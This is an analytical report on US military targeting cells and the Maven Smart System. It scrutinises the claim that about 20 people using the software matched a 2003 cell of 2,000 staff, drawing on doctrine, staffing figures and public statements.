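# Smaller targeting cells and what human targeteers still do

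## What a targeting cell does and who works in it

Targeting means choosing what to strike, working out how, and checking afterwards what the strike did. A targeting cell is the group in a headquarters that takes a possible target from detection to an approved and assigned strike. Intelligence analysts, operations officers, lawyers and targeteers work in it. Targeteers are specially trained to develop, check and document targets and to advise on how to strike them. Over the past few years the US military has given these cells software that takes over part of the staff work. Researchers say one Army headquarters, the 18th Airborne Corps, has used about 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 cell that had more than 2,000.

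The standard public account of targeting work is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting doctrine for US forces that fight together. It describes how the work should go, but commanders arrange their own staffs and may depart from doctrine in exceptional circumstances. ALSA, a center that drafts procedures for all the services, wrote a more detailed manual for fast-moving cases, *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022). Because its distribution is restricted, outsiders can name the steps and the people with some confidence but know much less about how long each step takes.

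### One missile launcher, from image to aftermath

US forces handle a single target in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a satellite photographs a long truck under netting at the edge of a wood.

In the **find** step, an imagery analyst suspects that a truck in an image is a ballistic missile launcher. At this point the truck is only an "emerging target", something worth evaluating. The staff can discard it, add it to the list of protected places, keep looking, leave it for the planners of a later day's strikes, or send it forward for quick action.

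**Fix.** Intelligence staff turn other sensors on the wood, perhaps a drone and a radio intercept, to confirm what the object is and where it is. A location accurate enough to find the truck again may be too rough for a guided weapon, so a certified analyst measures its exact position in three dimensions. Someone also estimates how long the launcher will stay, because the remaining steps must be finished before it leaves.

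**Track.** A sensor has to follow the truck until the effect of the strike is clear. If the drone loses the truck under a bridge, the cell goes back to fixing and possibly to finding.

**Target.** Much of the desk work happens in this step. Operations staff first validate the target by checking that striking it serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may use force. A targeteer compiles the record and helps frame the options. The weaponeer works out which weapon to use, how many and with what settings. Computer models take the target's size, shape and hardness, the damage wanted, and the altitude, range and angle of the attack, and return a predicted effect or a number of weapons. The number needed also depends on the chance that each weapon reaches the target. For example, using invented figures, if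 a rocket has a 0.8 chance of reaching a launcher and a 0.7 chance of wrecking it if it does, one rocket succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Two independent rockets succeed with probability 1 − 0.44², or about 0.81, and a commander who wants better than 0.9 needs three.

The collateral damage analyst then forecasts the harm that each option would do to civilians and civilian objects. If there is a farmhouse close to the truck, the weaponeer could have to choose a smaller warhead. The legal adviser, a military lawyer called a judge advocate, assesses whether the truck is a military objective, meaning an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. A launcher easily meets this definition, but the barn beside it may not. The lawyer also advises on proportionality, the rule that expected civilian harm must not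 be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

The commander who holds engagement authority, the power to approve a strike, or that commander's delegate makes the decision. Under the doctrine, they cannot decide based on the casualty estimate alone. If the expected harm exceeds a limit set for the theater, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

**Engage.** The staff send the order to the firing unit, such as a rocket battery, which has to receive and understand it. Checks on what is at the aim point continue until the strike, because a bus that pulls up beside the truck can still change the decision.

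**Assess.** Analysts look for the impact and make a first estimate of the damage. This first look normally provides too little evidence to justify a second strike, except after a confirmed miss. In a fuller assessment, analysts examine whether the launcher still works, whether the weapon performed as predicted, and what else the strike hit.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that finding, fixing, tracking and assessing mostly require sensors, while the target and engage steps require labor and decisions. Those two steps are therefore the natural place to look for staff savings. Roles can also be combined. An aircraft that carries both a camera and a weapon can complete the first five steps on its own, with a much shorter approval process, and in a small cell one person may do the work of two or three specialists.

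### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The launcher in the wood is a case for dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that nobody had planned to strike in the current cycle or that turned up too late for it. Deliberate targeting plans strikes on known targets ahead of time, either for a fixed hour or "on call", with a plan ready but no time set. The two categories differ in how much time is available. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it a mistake to equate "dynamic" with "mobile" and "deliberate" with "fixed", since planners can fit most mobile targets into the normal schedule.

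A time-sensitive target is a fleeting target of such high priority that the joint commander will divert sensors and weapons from other tasks to hit it. Launchers have long been a standard example, and U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Commander's Handbook for Joint Time-Sensitive Targeting* (2002) lists loaded launch vehicles. Commanders can decide much in advance, including who may approve a strike and how much risk to civilians is acceptable, which makes a quick decision possible later.

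Deliberate air strikes follow a cycle that begins 72 hours before the day of flying. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, breaks the cycle down as follows.

| Hours before the day of flying | Work | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Strategy staff turn the commander's guidance into direction for the air forces | Air operations directive |
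| 60 to 36 | Targeting staff develop, nominate and rank targets | Prioritized target list |
| 48 to 18 | Planners match weapons to targets and share out aircraft, crews and tankers | Master air attack plan, at about 24 hours |
| 18 to 12 | Staff fill in call signs, radio frequencies, refueling points and timings | Air tasking order, which assigns every flight of the day |

The units then fly for 24 hours, and assessment of the results feeds the next list. This process takes place in an air operations center, the headquarters that runs all air missions in a theater, where targeting is only one part of the work. Late changes are the main weakness, because the target list closes 36 hours before flying and swapping in a few dozen new priorities after that disrupts aircraft, tankers and timings throughout the plan. One of the two authors saw how much it frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded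 the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that newly important targets had to wait three or four days.

### Folders, lists and second looks

Once someone nominates an object (proposes that it be struck), a targeteer should open an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages under a single identifying code. The folder holds the intelligence on the object, along with planning and legal information.

A proposed target starts on a list of nominations and moves to a candidate list when the research on it meets the required standard. After validation, usually by a board, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if a strike on it must meet a condition, such as avoiding cluster munitions or consulting another agency first. The air, land and sea commands pick the targets they want struck in a given period from these two lists, and the joint commander approves a ranked version. The ranked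 list may contain more targets than the available forces can handle, so the staff draw a cut line through it to show how many they estimate the forces will reach. The line doesn't guarantee that any particular target will or won't be struck.

The no-strike list is a separate record of places that may not be targeted because international law or the rules of engagement protect them, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the war. A site can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, but the commander must have it removed from the list before a strike on it can be lawful. Staff are supposed to update the list continuously.

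Intelligence agencies can also vet a target, an optional step alongside validation in which they check whether the object matches its description in the folder. Their finding does not bind the commander. Expert review was already scarce in 2018, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against vetting every target because it would strain the agencies and take attention away from high-risk cases.

An approval also depends on information that can go out of date. A school may become a lawful target when enemy troops take up position in it and may stop being one when they leave. During execution, staff therefore have to check again that a planned target still serves the objectives and is still at the location given in its folder. Intelligence agencies should get another chance to object if considerable time has passed since validation. Forces must also call off an attack, even one already under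 way, once they can see that the target is no longer lawful. The Pentagon's detailed rules for this research ran to 230 pages in 2016. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reported that the rules warn in bold type that carelessness can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies. Dynamic targets fall under the same general standards, but forces may strike them with a less detailed description because there is less time to write one.

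### Why the cells were large

Targeting staffs ran into the hundreds partly because much of the labor went into moving information around. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that getting from a detection to a strike had taken "about eight or nine systems", with people carrying detections from one to the next. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, quotes him and Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven. Cukor estimated that staff spent about 3 percent of their time on analysis and the other 97 percent getting the data together. Both men have led the work that replaced the old methods, and Cukor's figure is a recollection, not a time study, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact number.

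Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco support this general picture, describing air planners who build the prioritized target list in Excel and present it in PowerPoint, with different versions at different commands. They report that at nearly every command they visited or spoke with, someone joked that Microsoft Office was the main weapon system. Secrecy rules and poor communications often kept people from working on a shared drive, so they edited separate copies and reconciled them afterwards. If staff had moved a site from the target list to the no-strike list and a planner was still using the previous day's file, aircraft might bomb the site.

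Planners also had to contact individual flying units to learn which weapons, aircraft and crews would be available. The 2002 handbook on time-sensitive targets includes worksheets for nominating a target, authorizing its prosecution, clearing the execution and reporting the results, so even urgent targets involved paperwork. Each day has a new air tasking order that takes 72 hours to prepare, so three orders are in preparation at any moment while a fourth is being carried out. The work continues through the night, and posts that must be staffed around the clock need several people working in shifts.

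People outside the room also did a lot of the work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a "federated" arrangement in which a theater headquarters can hand target research, weaponeering, collateral damage estimates and damage assessment to intelligence agencies and commands elsewhere. Comparing cell sizes requires first deciding whether the definition of a cell includes these people.

### The Maven Smart System

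This work now centers on the Maven Smart System (MSS), the US military's main platform for displaying intelligence, managing targets and passing on strike orders. It combines many data feeds on a single map. MSS grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring artificial intelligence to its forces. Google took part early on but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data analytics company, replaced it and has been the main contractor since. The 18th Airborne Corps first tried MSS in August 2020, without much success, but had made it central to its targeting by 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Users now include the Joint Staff, the intelligence agencies and NATO allies. The number of users passed 20,000 in 2025, and CSIS infer roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's own claim that the user base doubles every six months. By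 early 2026, MSS licenses were held by every combatant command, the top-level US headquarters responsible for a region or a global function. In March 2026, the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered that MSS become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defense budget.

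## The comparison of 2,000 staff in 2003 with 20 today

The comparison comes from a short passage in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in August 2024. Probasco wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps had used MSS to "match the performance" of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which she said was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell, she wrote, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

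She cites no source for either number and does not define "performance", which could mean the time between spotting a target and sending the order to fire, the number of targets a cell processes in a day, or how often it picks the right ones. A small team might equal a large one on speed and do much worse on accuracy, so people outside the project cannot tell which of these the corps matched.

### What the researchers saw

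Probasco's procurement study examines how soldiers and software companies built MSS. She notes that the details of the system and its use were not her focus and would be inappropriate to publish, so the staffing figures are background.

Her team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The project was a formal collaboration between CSET, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and the corps, which shared data from MSS and let the researchers attend training. Few outsiders get that kind of access, and it is the best reason to believe the figure of 20. It also means that many of the people who could vouch for the result had helped to build the system. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who ran the corps's work on MSS, gave several interviews. War Room, the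 US Army War College's podcast, describes him as one of the system's key architects.

The corps developed MSS through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practiced the whole targeting sequence, beginning with simple simulations and ending with live rounds against practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so they could regularly see what failed and try again. Other services and combatant commands joined in October 2021 and connected their own software, and NATO members took part in 2023.

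In her conclusion, Probasco credits the match with the 2003 cell to Scarlet Dragon, so the result comes from an exercise. She does not say which exercise it was, or whether the corps tried to reproduce the 2003 cell's workload.

### How the claim grew

By July 2026 the wording had become stronger. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people "accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000 personnel" in 2003. Elsewhere they call the 2003 group a team of 2,000, whereas the earlier version said these people supported a cell. They also use "20 do the work of 2,000" as a yardstick for what software might achieve in ammunition supply and air planning.

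They refer to an analysis of MSS by APL and CSET that showed the reduction from 2,000 to 20. For this they cite the 2024 brief, where the passage has no footnote. APL may well hold a fuller analysis of the corps's data, but the published sources go back no further than the brief. One of the two authors saw the 2003 campaign up close, so the 2,000 figure may come partly from personal knowledge.

The date is also uncertain. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the result in 2022. The 2024 brief gives no date, and a reader could place the result in 2023 or early 2024, when the team did its research. If 2022 is right, the corps achieved the result before the exercise the researchers watched, and the researchers must have learned of it from participants or stored data. The kind of targeting differs too. The 2024 comparison was with a cell that handled fleeting targets, but the 2026 paper describes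 the corps's success as being in deliberate targeting.

The 2026 paper goes directly from the 20-person team to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began early that year. It cites media reports that MSS helped sustain the pace of the strikes. Those reports are not evidence that a team of 20 ran the targeting for a war, although a reader could easily get that impression.

### What 2,000 people did in 2003

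The closest match for the larger number is the staff of the entire air operations center in Saudi Arabia. At the end of the main fighting, the air command compiled its figures in a report dated 30 April, the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003). The report lists 672 people in the center before the war and 1,966 on 21 March, two days after the start of the period it covers. Probasco does not mention the center, so linking her "more than two thousand" to it is an inference. The numbers are close, but 1,966 is slightly too low.

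Its staff did more than look for fleeting targets. Over the 720 hours from 19 March to 18 April, coalition aircraft flew 41,404 sorties, or about 1,380 a day, including 6,193 by Air Force tankers. The command estimated that its staff managed 1,200 airspace control measures a day, such as corridors and restricted areas. Components nominated 30,542 aim points for planned strikes. An aim point is the exact spot a weapon should hit, and a large building may have several. The command also counted 55 search and rescue missions and 158 missions to drop leaflets.

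Time-sensitive targets were a small part of this. Commanders limited the category to leaders, weapons of mass destruction and terrorists, and the air command counted 156 missions against them: 102 for weapons of mass destruction, 50 for leaders and 4 for terrorists. It counted another 686 missions against "dynamic" targets, which were mobile or otherwise important. It attacked these with the same tools, by diverting aircraft already in the air. The two categories total 842 missions, or 28 a day.

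The center's total staff is a poor measure of the labor these missions took. If all 1,966 people had worked only on these 842 missions, 12 hours a day for 30 days, each mission would have taken about 840 hours of labor, or 21 working weeks. Yet Kometer (2007) reports in *Command in Air War* that the cell sometimes went from an intelligence tip to a bomb drop in 15 minutes, so most of the people in the center were clearly doing other work.

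Kometer, an Air Force officer, also writes that the cell was on the operations floor and divided Iraq into northern, southern and western sectors. Its chief watched for tips and decided whether something counted as a target under the day's guidance. Attack coordinators searched for a suitable aircraft or missile nearby, targeteers worked on the target, and liaison officers from the Army and Navy offered their own services' missiles.

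His description lists roles without giving a total. If each sector had two attack coordinators and two targeteers, the cell would have had 15 people on duty, including a chief and two liaison officers. That is a guess, and the true number could be several times higher, but even then it would be much closer to 20 than to 2,000.

The equivalent cell for Afghanistan in 2001 had five members: a chief, a liaison officer for Predator drones, a manager for the sensors and two targeteers. According to Kometer, after the first week they coordinated on almost every attack mission. Small targeting cells are much older than MSS, but they could be small because they relied on a large staff outside the cell. In 2001 the lawyer worked in another part of the building and the specialists who measured exact coordinates worked in a different building, so cell members phoned, emailed or walked around collecting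 signatures on a spreadsheet.

This dependence allows a sympathetic reading of "benefitted from". Many people outside the cell worked on each fleeting target, and MSS may let 20 people manage without some of them. But a count of the 2003 supporters on this basis should also include those outside Saudi Arabia. Kometer mentions 1,500 support people at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, where analysts studied the output of drones and U-2 spy planes. Kometer also mentions operators in Nevada who flew some of the drones. Adding Langley would bring the total to nearly 3,500, minus anyone counted twice.

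| Group | People | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time-critical targeting cell, Afghanistan, 2001 | 5 | Kometer |
| Whole air operations center before the 2003 war | 672 | U.S. Air Force |
| Whole air operations center on 21 March 2003 | 1,966 | U.S. Air Force |
| Support people at Langley, 2003 | 1,500 | Kometer |
| Staff from which the 2003 cell "benefitted" | More than 2,000 | Probasco |
| Corps targeting cell using MSS | About 20 | Probasco |

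Even with an agreed headcount, it would be hard to say what standard the 2003 cell set. Kometer writes of more than 50 rapid-reaction raids, while the air command counted 156 time-sensitive missions. The number of missions is also a poor guide to capacity. With 842 missions in 720 hours, the cell averaged about 1.2 an hour, but that may be because the sensors found few such targets. An exercise team could match that rate and still fall far short of the 1,000 decisions an hour that army leaders want.

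Results are even harder to compare. Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who commanded the air campaign, said afterwards that he "never received adequate, timely feedback" on what his strikes had achieved. On the second day of the war, his strategy staff could not tell him what his forces had done. Kometer's account describes speed and teamwork that the cell's members could be proud of, but it includes little evidence for comparing the effects of their strikes with those of a later team.

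### Who is outside the 20

Probasco does not break down the 20 by role. They work in the corps's targeting cell, so the figure excludes the crews who fire the rockets and probably intelligence analysts elsewhere who supply reports and examine images. She also does not say whether the 20 people cover one shift or the whole day. If every post needs two people working 12-hour shifts, a cell with 20 posts employs 40 people. The air command's figure of 1,966 is a count of the center's personnel, not just those on duty at one time.

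The software depends on another group of workers. Probasco confirmed that 21 companies had taken part in developing MSS, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. One contractor recruited and managed the others, and another tested the system continuously. People also have to label the images used to train computer-vision models. During exercises, company engineers worked alongside the soldiers, teaching them the system and noting which features annoyed them. Palantir's engineers also went with the corps on several deployments abroad. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, they could ask the developers to improve it. Without this help, a cell of 20 might have found the software much less useful.

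Adding all these people to the 20 would be unfair, though, unless the same rule for who counts also applies to the 2003 figure. Developers' work serves thousands of users at once, and the 2003 center also relied on software that contractors had built. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves warn that leaders who see how well such systems handle information may underestimate how many people are involved in a decision.

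The work of the two cells also differed. An army cell sends a target and an order to a rocket or artillery unit. Air planners also have to arrange aircraft, crews and tankers. They leave much of the detail to the flying units, whose own planners are not in the center's headcount. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the air process significantly more complex than the army one.

The U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* illustrates the difference with a B-1 bomber that was flying home from a planned mission when it received orders to strike a leadership target elsewhere in Iraq. After the strike, the crew were ready to leave when American soldiers under attack from Republican Guard troops called for help. The bomber turned back, and its crew worked with the soldiers and the targeting cell to bomb the Iraqi positions.

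Unlike firing at practice targets, strikes of this kind put civilians and aircrews at risk. Stutz (2003), in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*, reported that the 2003 team had to estimate collateral damage before each strike. Coalition aircrews reported 1,224 incidents of antiaircraft fire and 1,660 missile or rocket launches, according to the U.S. Air Force, and the coalition lost 20 manned aircraft, seven of them to the enemy.

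Exercises have one major advantage over wars as tests, because the organizers know what they placed on the range and can measure how often a cell chose the right targets and how often it rejected the wrong ones. Probasco's brief gives no such figures for Scarlet Dragon.

### A Palantir executive's figures

In March 2026 Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, made a different comparison with 2003 on Bloomberg television. According to the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), he said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the earlier war took roughly 50 to 100 people six months, while in the war with Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reports that Sankar, whose company has an obvious interest in such claims, also argued that people would remember the Iran war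 as the first large combat operation really driven by AI.

His numbers allow a calculation that Probasco's do not, because they include time and output as well as people. Six months is about 26 weeks, so for 2003:

- 50 people × 26 weeks ÷ 1,000 targets = 1.3 person-weeks per target
- 100 people × 26 weeks ÷ 1,000 targets = 2.6 person-weeks per target

For 2026, one person working for two weeks on 2,000 targets comes to 0.001 person-weeks per target. Productivity is therefore between 1,300 and 2,600 times as high as in 2003.

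This does not fit the 2,000-to-20 claim, which implies a 100-fold gain if both cells did the same work in the same time. Sankar's planning team for 2003 is also 20 to 40 times smaller than Probasco's staff of 2,000. If 2,000 people had spent six months on his 1,000 targets, each target would have taken a year of one person's work. The two figures may describe different jobs, in which case neither supports the other. Sankar was talking about planning before a war, and Probasco about a cell that dealt with fleeting targets during one.

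His numbers also don't match his conclusion that Palantir was making service members "50 times more productive than the adversary". He gave no staffing figures for any adversary. He may have been thinking of the drop from 50 planners to one, but that leaves out the shorter time and the doubled number of targets, which by his own figures multiply the gain by another 26.

The target counts are believable. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported on 5 March that US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets since the previous week, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The air command's list for 2003 shows about 4,300 aim points struck, excluding those hit in close air support and similar battlefield missions. If a planned target had four aim points on average, that would be a little over 1,000 targets.

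The single-person figure is much harder to believe. Two 40-hour weeks contain 80 hours, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each of 2,000 targets. In that time a planner could look over a record others had prepared or accept a weapon the software had suggested, but could not research a site, consult a lawyer and weigh the danger to its neighbors. Other people may have done that work earlier or elsewhere, the software may have taken over some of it, or some of it may not have been done at all. Sankar's figures don't show which of these happened, and the three possibilities have very different consequences for the people living near the targets.

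### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair test would give two teams the same nominations on the same range, including decoys, protected sites and targets that change during the test. One team would use MSS and the other the older tools. Ideally the same soldiers would use both, on different days and with new sets of targets. Otherwise a difference in results might come from training or talent rather than the tools. This is a concern because, according to Kometer, a similar cell that the Air Force set up for an experiment in 2004 used much the same process as in 2003, but its team was not as well trained.

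The researchers would then add up the hours of everyone who worked on a target, including analysts at distant bases, lawyers, planners in firing or flying units and the engineers who keep the software running. They would count development costs separately, since these do not rise with each new target. The test should also last long enough for people to get tired and for shifts to hand over work, because a team that performs well for an afternoon might not do so for a month, the length of the 2003 campaign.

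Most of all, the researchers would have to record errors alongside speed. Suppose, hypothetically, that two teams each approve 100 targets in ten hours. The first has 20 people and approves six wrong targets, while the second has 60 people and approves one. The smaller team spends two person-hours on each approval and the larger team spends six. Anyone who compares only the headcounts will see a threefold gain and overlook the five additional wrong targets.

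## Which staff work the software takes over

Software can save a targeting cell labor in two ways. One is recognition, in which trained models mark objects such as launchers in satellite images so that analysts don't have to search for them. The other is integration, which puts data from many systems in one place and passes records from desk to desk without anyone retyping them. Integration needs little or no artificial intelligence.

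The corps has used both from the start. According to MeriTalk (2024), John Cogbill, one of the corps's generals, said that Scarlet Dragon began by taking in data, running AI on it to find possible targets, and passing those digitally to a shooter. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a set of unofficial notes on a March 2026 talk by Cameron Stanley, reports him saying that giving AI to individual operators fixes only one link in the chain if the work around them stays the same.

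If most of the staff saving comes from integration, a headquarters can run a smaller targeting cell without relying on a model to identify targets.

### From raw data to a target record

The first job the software takes over is gathering data. Probasco reports that without MSS, the army staff who coordinate artillery and missile fire had no easy access to satellite images, and analysts moved between terminals, sometimes with printouts. MSS puts the feeds on one map. CSIS, citing the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Stanley said in September 2026 that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now get them in minutes with detections already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The weakness is that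 the map can look complete even when a feed is out of date or secrecy rules keep it out.

The next step is finding military objects in the images, which analysts used to search by eye. In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer at the corps, describes a set of Maven algorithms that search optical and radar satellite images for missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. The detections appear in MSS, where the artillery intelligence officer and the imagery analysts see them at the same time. Analysts accept or reject detections, and their answers help developers improve the models.

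Software has often failed at this step. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first algorithms Project Maven sent to US forces in Somalia assessed each frame of drone video separately, so the marks flickered on and off. The algorithms also marked so much that analysts soon stopped using them. Project Maven then sent someone who knew drone analysis to work alongside the analysts, and eventually an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen. Later models were better but still unreliable in places, and operators at the corps switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can report a wrong answer with high confidence, so staff can't safely check only the low-confidence results.

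Merging reports means working out whether, for example, a satellite detection, a radio intercept and a drone clip all concern the same truck. Analysts used to do this by comparing outputs from systems with different formats. MSS shows the reports together on its map and connects related ones. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. Ideally, the staff end up with one record per object, but a bad match can list one truck as two targets or two trucks as one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect some users to cross-check less because they assume the system has already done it.

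The staff then decide which detections to pursue and build a target folder for each. They compare a detection with guidance the commander has approved, including a list of the most valuable kinds of target and a table of how to attack them. Accepted detections go to Target Workbench, the part of MSS where staff rank targets. In Stanley's demonstration, according to Flecto, one click put a detected vehicle on a board that tracks each target until work on it is complete. MSS also builds and shares the folders for army targets, work that used to involve a lot of copying. But software can only fill a folder with information that someone has collected. If nobody has checked who uses a building now, a folder compiled in seconds will lack that information but may still look as thorough as one that took an analyst all day.

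### From the record to the strike and back

To propose a weapon, staff used to ask units what they had available. An algorithm in MSS now ranks the aircraft or launchers nearby, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Ranking is a narrower job than weaponeering, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software is unlikely to do reliably. Even a simple ranking can fail if data about friendly forces are missing. In their example, a squadron has two F-35s and two pilots free for a mission. Unless the system holds the pilots' qualifications, someone still has to call the squadron to find out whether they may fire the missile.

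MSS also sends the request for approval up the chain of command, a step staff otherwise handle by hand. In a January 2023 exercise with Central Command, the corps showed it could complete its review of sensitive targets within two hours. Chabrier-Montijo doesn't say how long the review took before or how many targets it covered. Digital routing removes the delay in delivering a request, but approvers still need as much time to read it properly.

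After a person approves the strike, MSS passes the target data and the firing order to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which the Army and Marine Corps use to control artillery. In the January 2023 exercise, the corps sent targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds. It also sent targets through an air operations center to a B-52, which dropped live bombs on Fort Liberty in North Carolina.

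A direct link prevents copying errors, which can kill people. Manson describes a strike in Afghanistan in 2001 in which the device used to call it in ran out of battery. When it came back on, the coordinates had reset to its own position, and the missile hit the Americans using the device. A digital link will still transmit a wrong coordinate, though. The receiving systems also have to be able to handle the volume of data. MSS can connect to an older targeting system called JADOCS, but Chabrier-Montijo writes that the corps doesn't use it because it can't process the increased data.

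After the strike, users can follow its effects through the sensors and store the damage assessment in MSS, where the next shift can find it. There is little to store if no sensor gets a clear view of the site. The software mostly saves work in filing and retrieval. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write only that language models could speed up the processing of these reports.

### The air tasking cycle as a forecast

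The most detailed public estimate of what such software could save is for air planning. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco went through the 72-hour air tasking cycle stage by stage and asked what a system like MSS would change. All the savings below are projections, because the system they propose does not exist.

| Stage | Hours allotted | What software would do | Projected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
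| Target list | 24 | Keep one current set of target records for all commands and produce slides on demand | Staff savings comparable to the corps's, in an unspecified number of hours |
| Weaponeering | 30, shared with allocation | Show which weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers are available | Less time spent contacting units |
| Allocation | 30, shared with weaponeering | Work out a schedule in minutes | A few hours in place of 12 to 18, including review |
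| Order writing | 6 | Fill in the details and generate the orders | Only the time for review and approval remains |

The forecast for the target list applies the corps's experience to the air process, which routinely handles hundreds of targets per cycle. It therefore depends on the claim that 20 people matched the work of 2,000, and is open to the same doubts.

In weaponeering, software saves work by making information easier to get. Flying units usually promise a set number of flights each day with a general-purpose load of weapons, since nobody can know exactly what will be available. Planners at the air operations center match those flights to targets. If a target needs an unusual load, the planners and the unit have to discuss it. A shared database would save them some calls, but experienced crews and planners would still make the choices.

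Allocation is the best candidate for automation because it resembles a problem that parcel companies solve every day. Software could quickly work out how one late target affects the rest of the plan and offer planners a few options. The current figure of 12 to 18 hours comes from a 2005 study by three Air Force officers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compared it with a 2024 Air Force manual and concluded that the timelines were about the same, which supports the older figure but is not a new measurement.

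Software already does part of the order writing. The Theater Battle Management Core System, which the Air Force first fielded in 2000 and 2001, turns the attack plan into formal orders. A new system would also fill in the details of each flight and could prepare versions allies are allowed to see.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the software would accelerate steps taking 60 of the 72 hours. The times allotted to those steps add up to 60 hours, but the target list and weaponeering stages overlap by 12, so the steps occupy 48 hours of the cycle. The two authors don't estimate how long the new cycle would be. If "a few hours" means three and reviewing the orders takes one, allocation would be 9 to 15 hours shorter and order writing 5 hours shorter. The cycle would then take between 52 and 58 hours, before any saving on the target list. That would help a commander who wants to change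 tomorrow's targets, but it is far less than a hundredfold gain in speed.

The labor estimate is even vaguer, because they give no headcount for any stage. They also consider data access harder than programming. Information about crews, aircraft and weapons is kept in squadron spreadsheets, and the people who maintain it worry that others will misread it or find mistakes. The savings in the table would come from shared data, automatically produced documents and scheduling, and none of them depends on recognizing an object in an image.

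### Recognition or integration

Drew Cukor's rough estimate that analysts spent 97 percent of their time on gathering and 3 percent on analysis is the strongest statement in favor of integration. It also shows how the two kinds of saving interact. The table divides 100 hours of an analyst's old working time this way and applies a tenfold improvement to each part.

| Change | Hours gathering | Hours analyzing | Total | Gain |
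|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 3 | 100 | |
| Gathering ten times faster | 9.7 | 3 | 12.7 | 7.9 times |
| Analysis ten times faster | 97 | 0.3 | 97.3 | 1.03 times |
| Both ten times faster | 9.7 | 0.3 | 10 | 10 times |
| No gathering at all | 0 | 3 | 3 | 33 times |

On these numbers, faster analysis makes almost no difference to staffing until gathering takes fewer people. Eliminating gathering completely would reduce a staff of 2,000 to 60. The further cut to 20 would have to come from faster analysis, tasks moved outside the cell, or a difference in the work itself.

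This calculation is limited because Cukor was talking about analysis, while a targeting staff also includes planners, lawyers and others. It is also unclear whether he would count the hours people spent searching images for a truck as gathering. If so, some of the credit that the table gives to integration belongs to recognition models.

Stanley's account of one system replacing many supports the same conclusion as Cukor's. He put the number of systems replaced at "about eight or nine" in March 2026 and "six, eight, ten" in September, so neither figure is a careful count. The number of systems also doesn't show how many people worked at each. According to Briefly's *The Pentagon provided a rare inside look at Palantir's Project Maven*, Stanley also said that the process he demonstrated had "literally" taken hours at the start. Chabrier-Montijo writes of a reduction from days to minutes, but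 neither man cites a timed test.

The boldest claim for recognition, cited by CSIS, comes from an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book, who said that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a fivefold increase. If the two gains multiply, a job that once took 50 minutes now takes one. The claim comes without a named task, a baseline time or a test, and the official's agency had a stake in the success of Maven's computer-vision models because it produced them. CSIS also describe the 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war as ten times what was possible before MSS. If both tenfold figures measured the same thing, computer vision would explain the entire gain and integration none of it, which is very hard to reconcile with Cukor's account. More likely, one figure is for the speed of a task and the other is for the number of targets struck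 in a day. Neither measures staff, since a cell that works ten times faster can keep all its people and process ten times as many targets.

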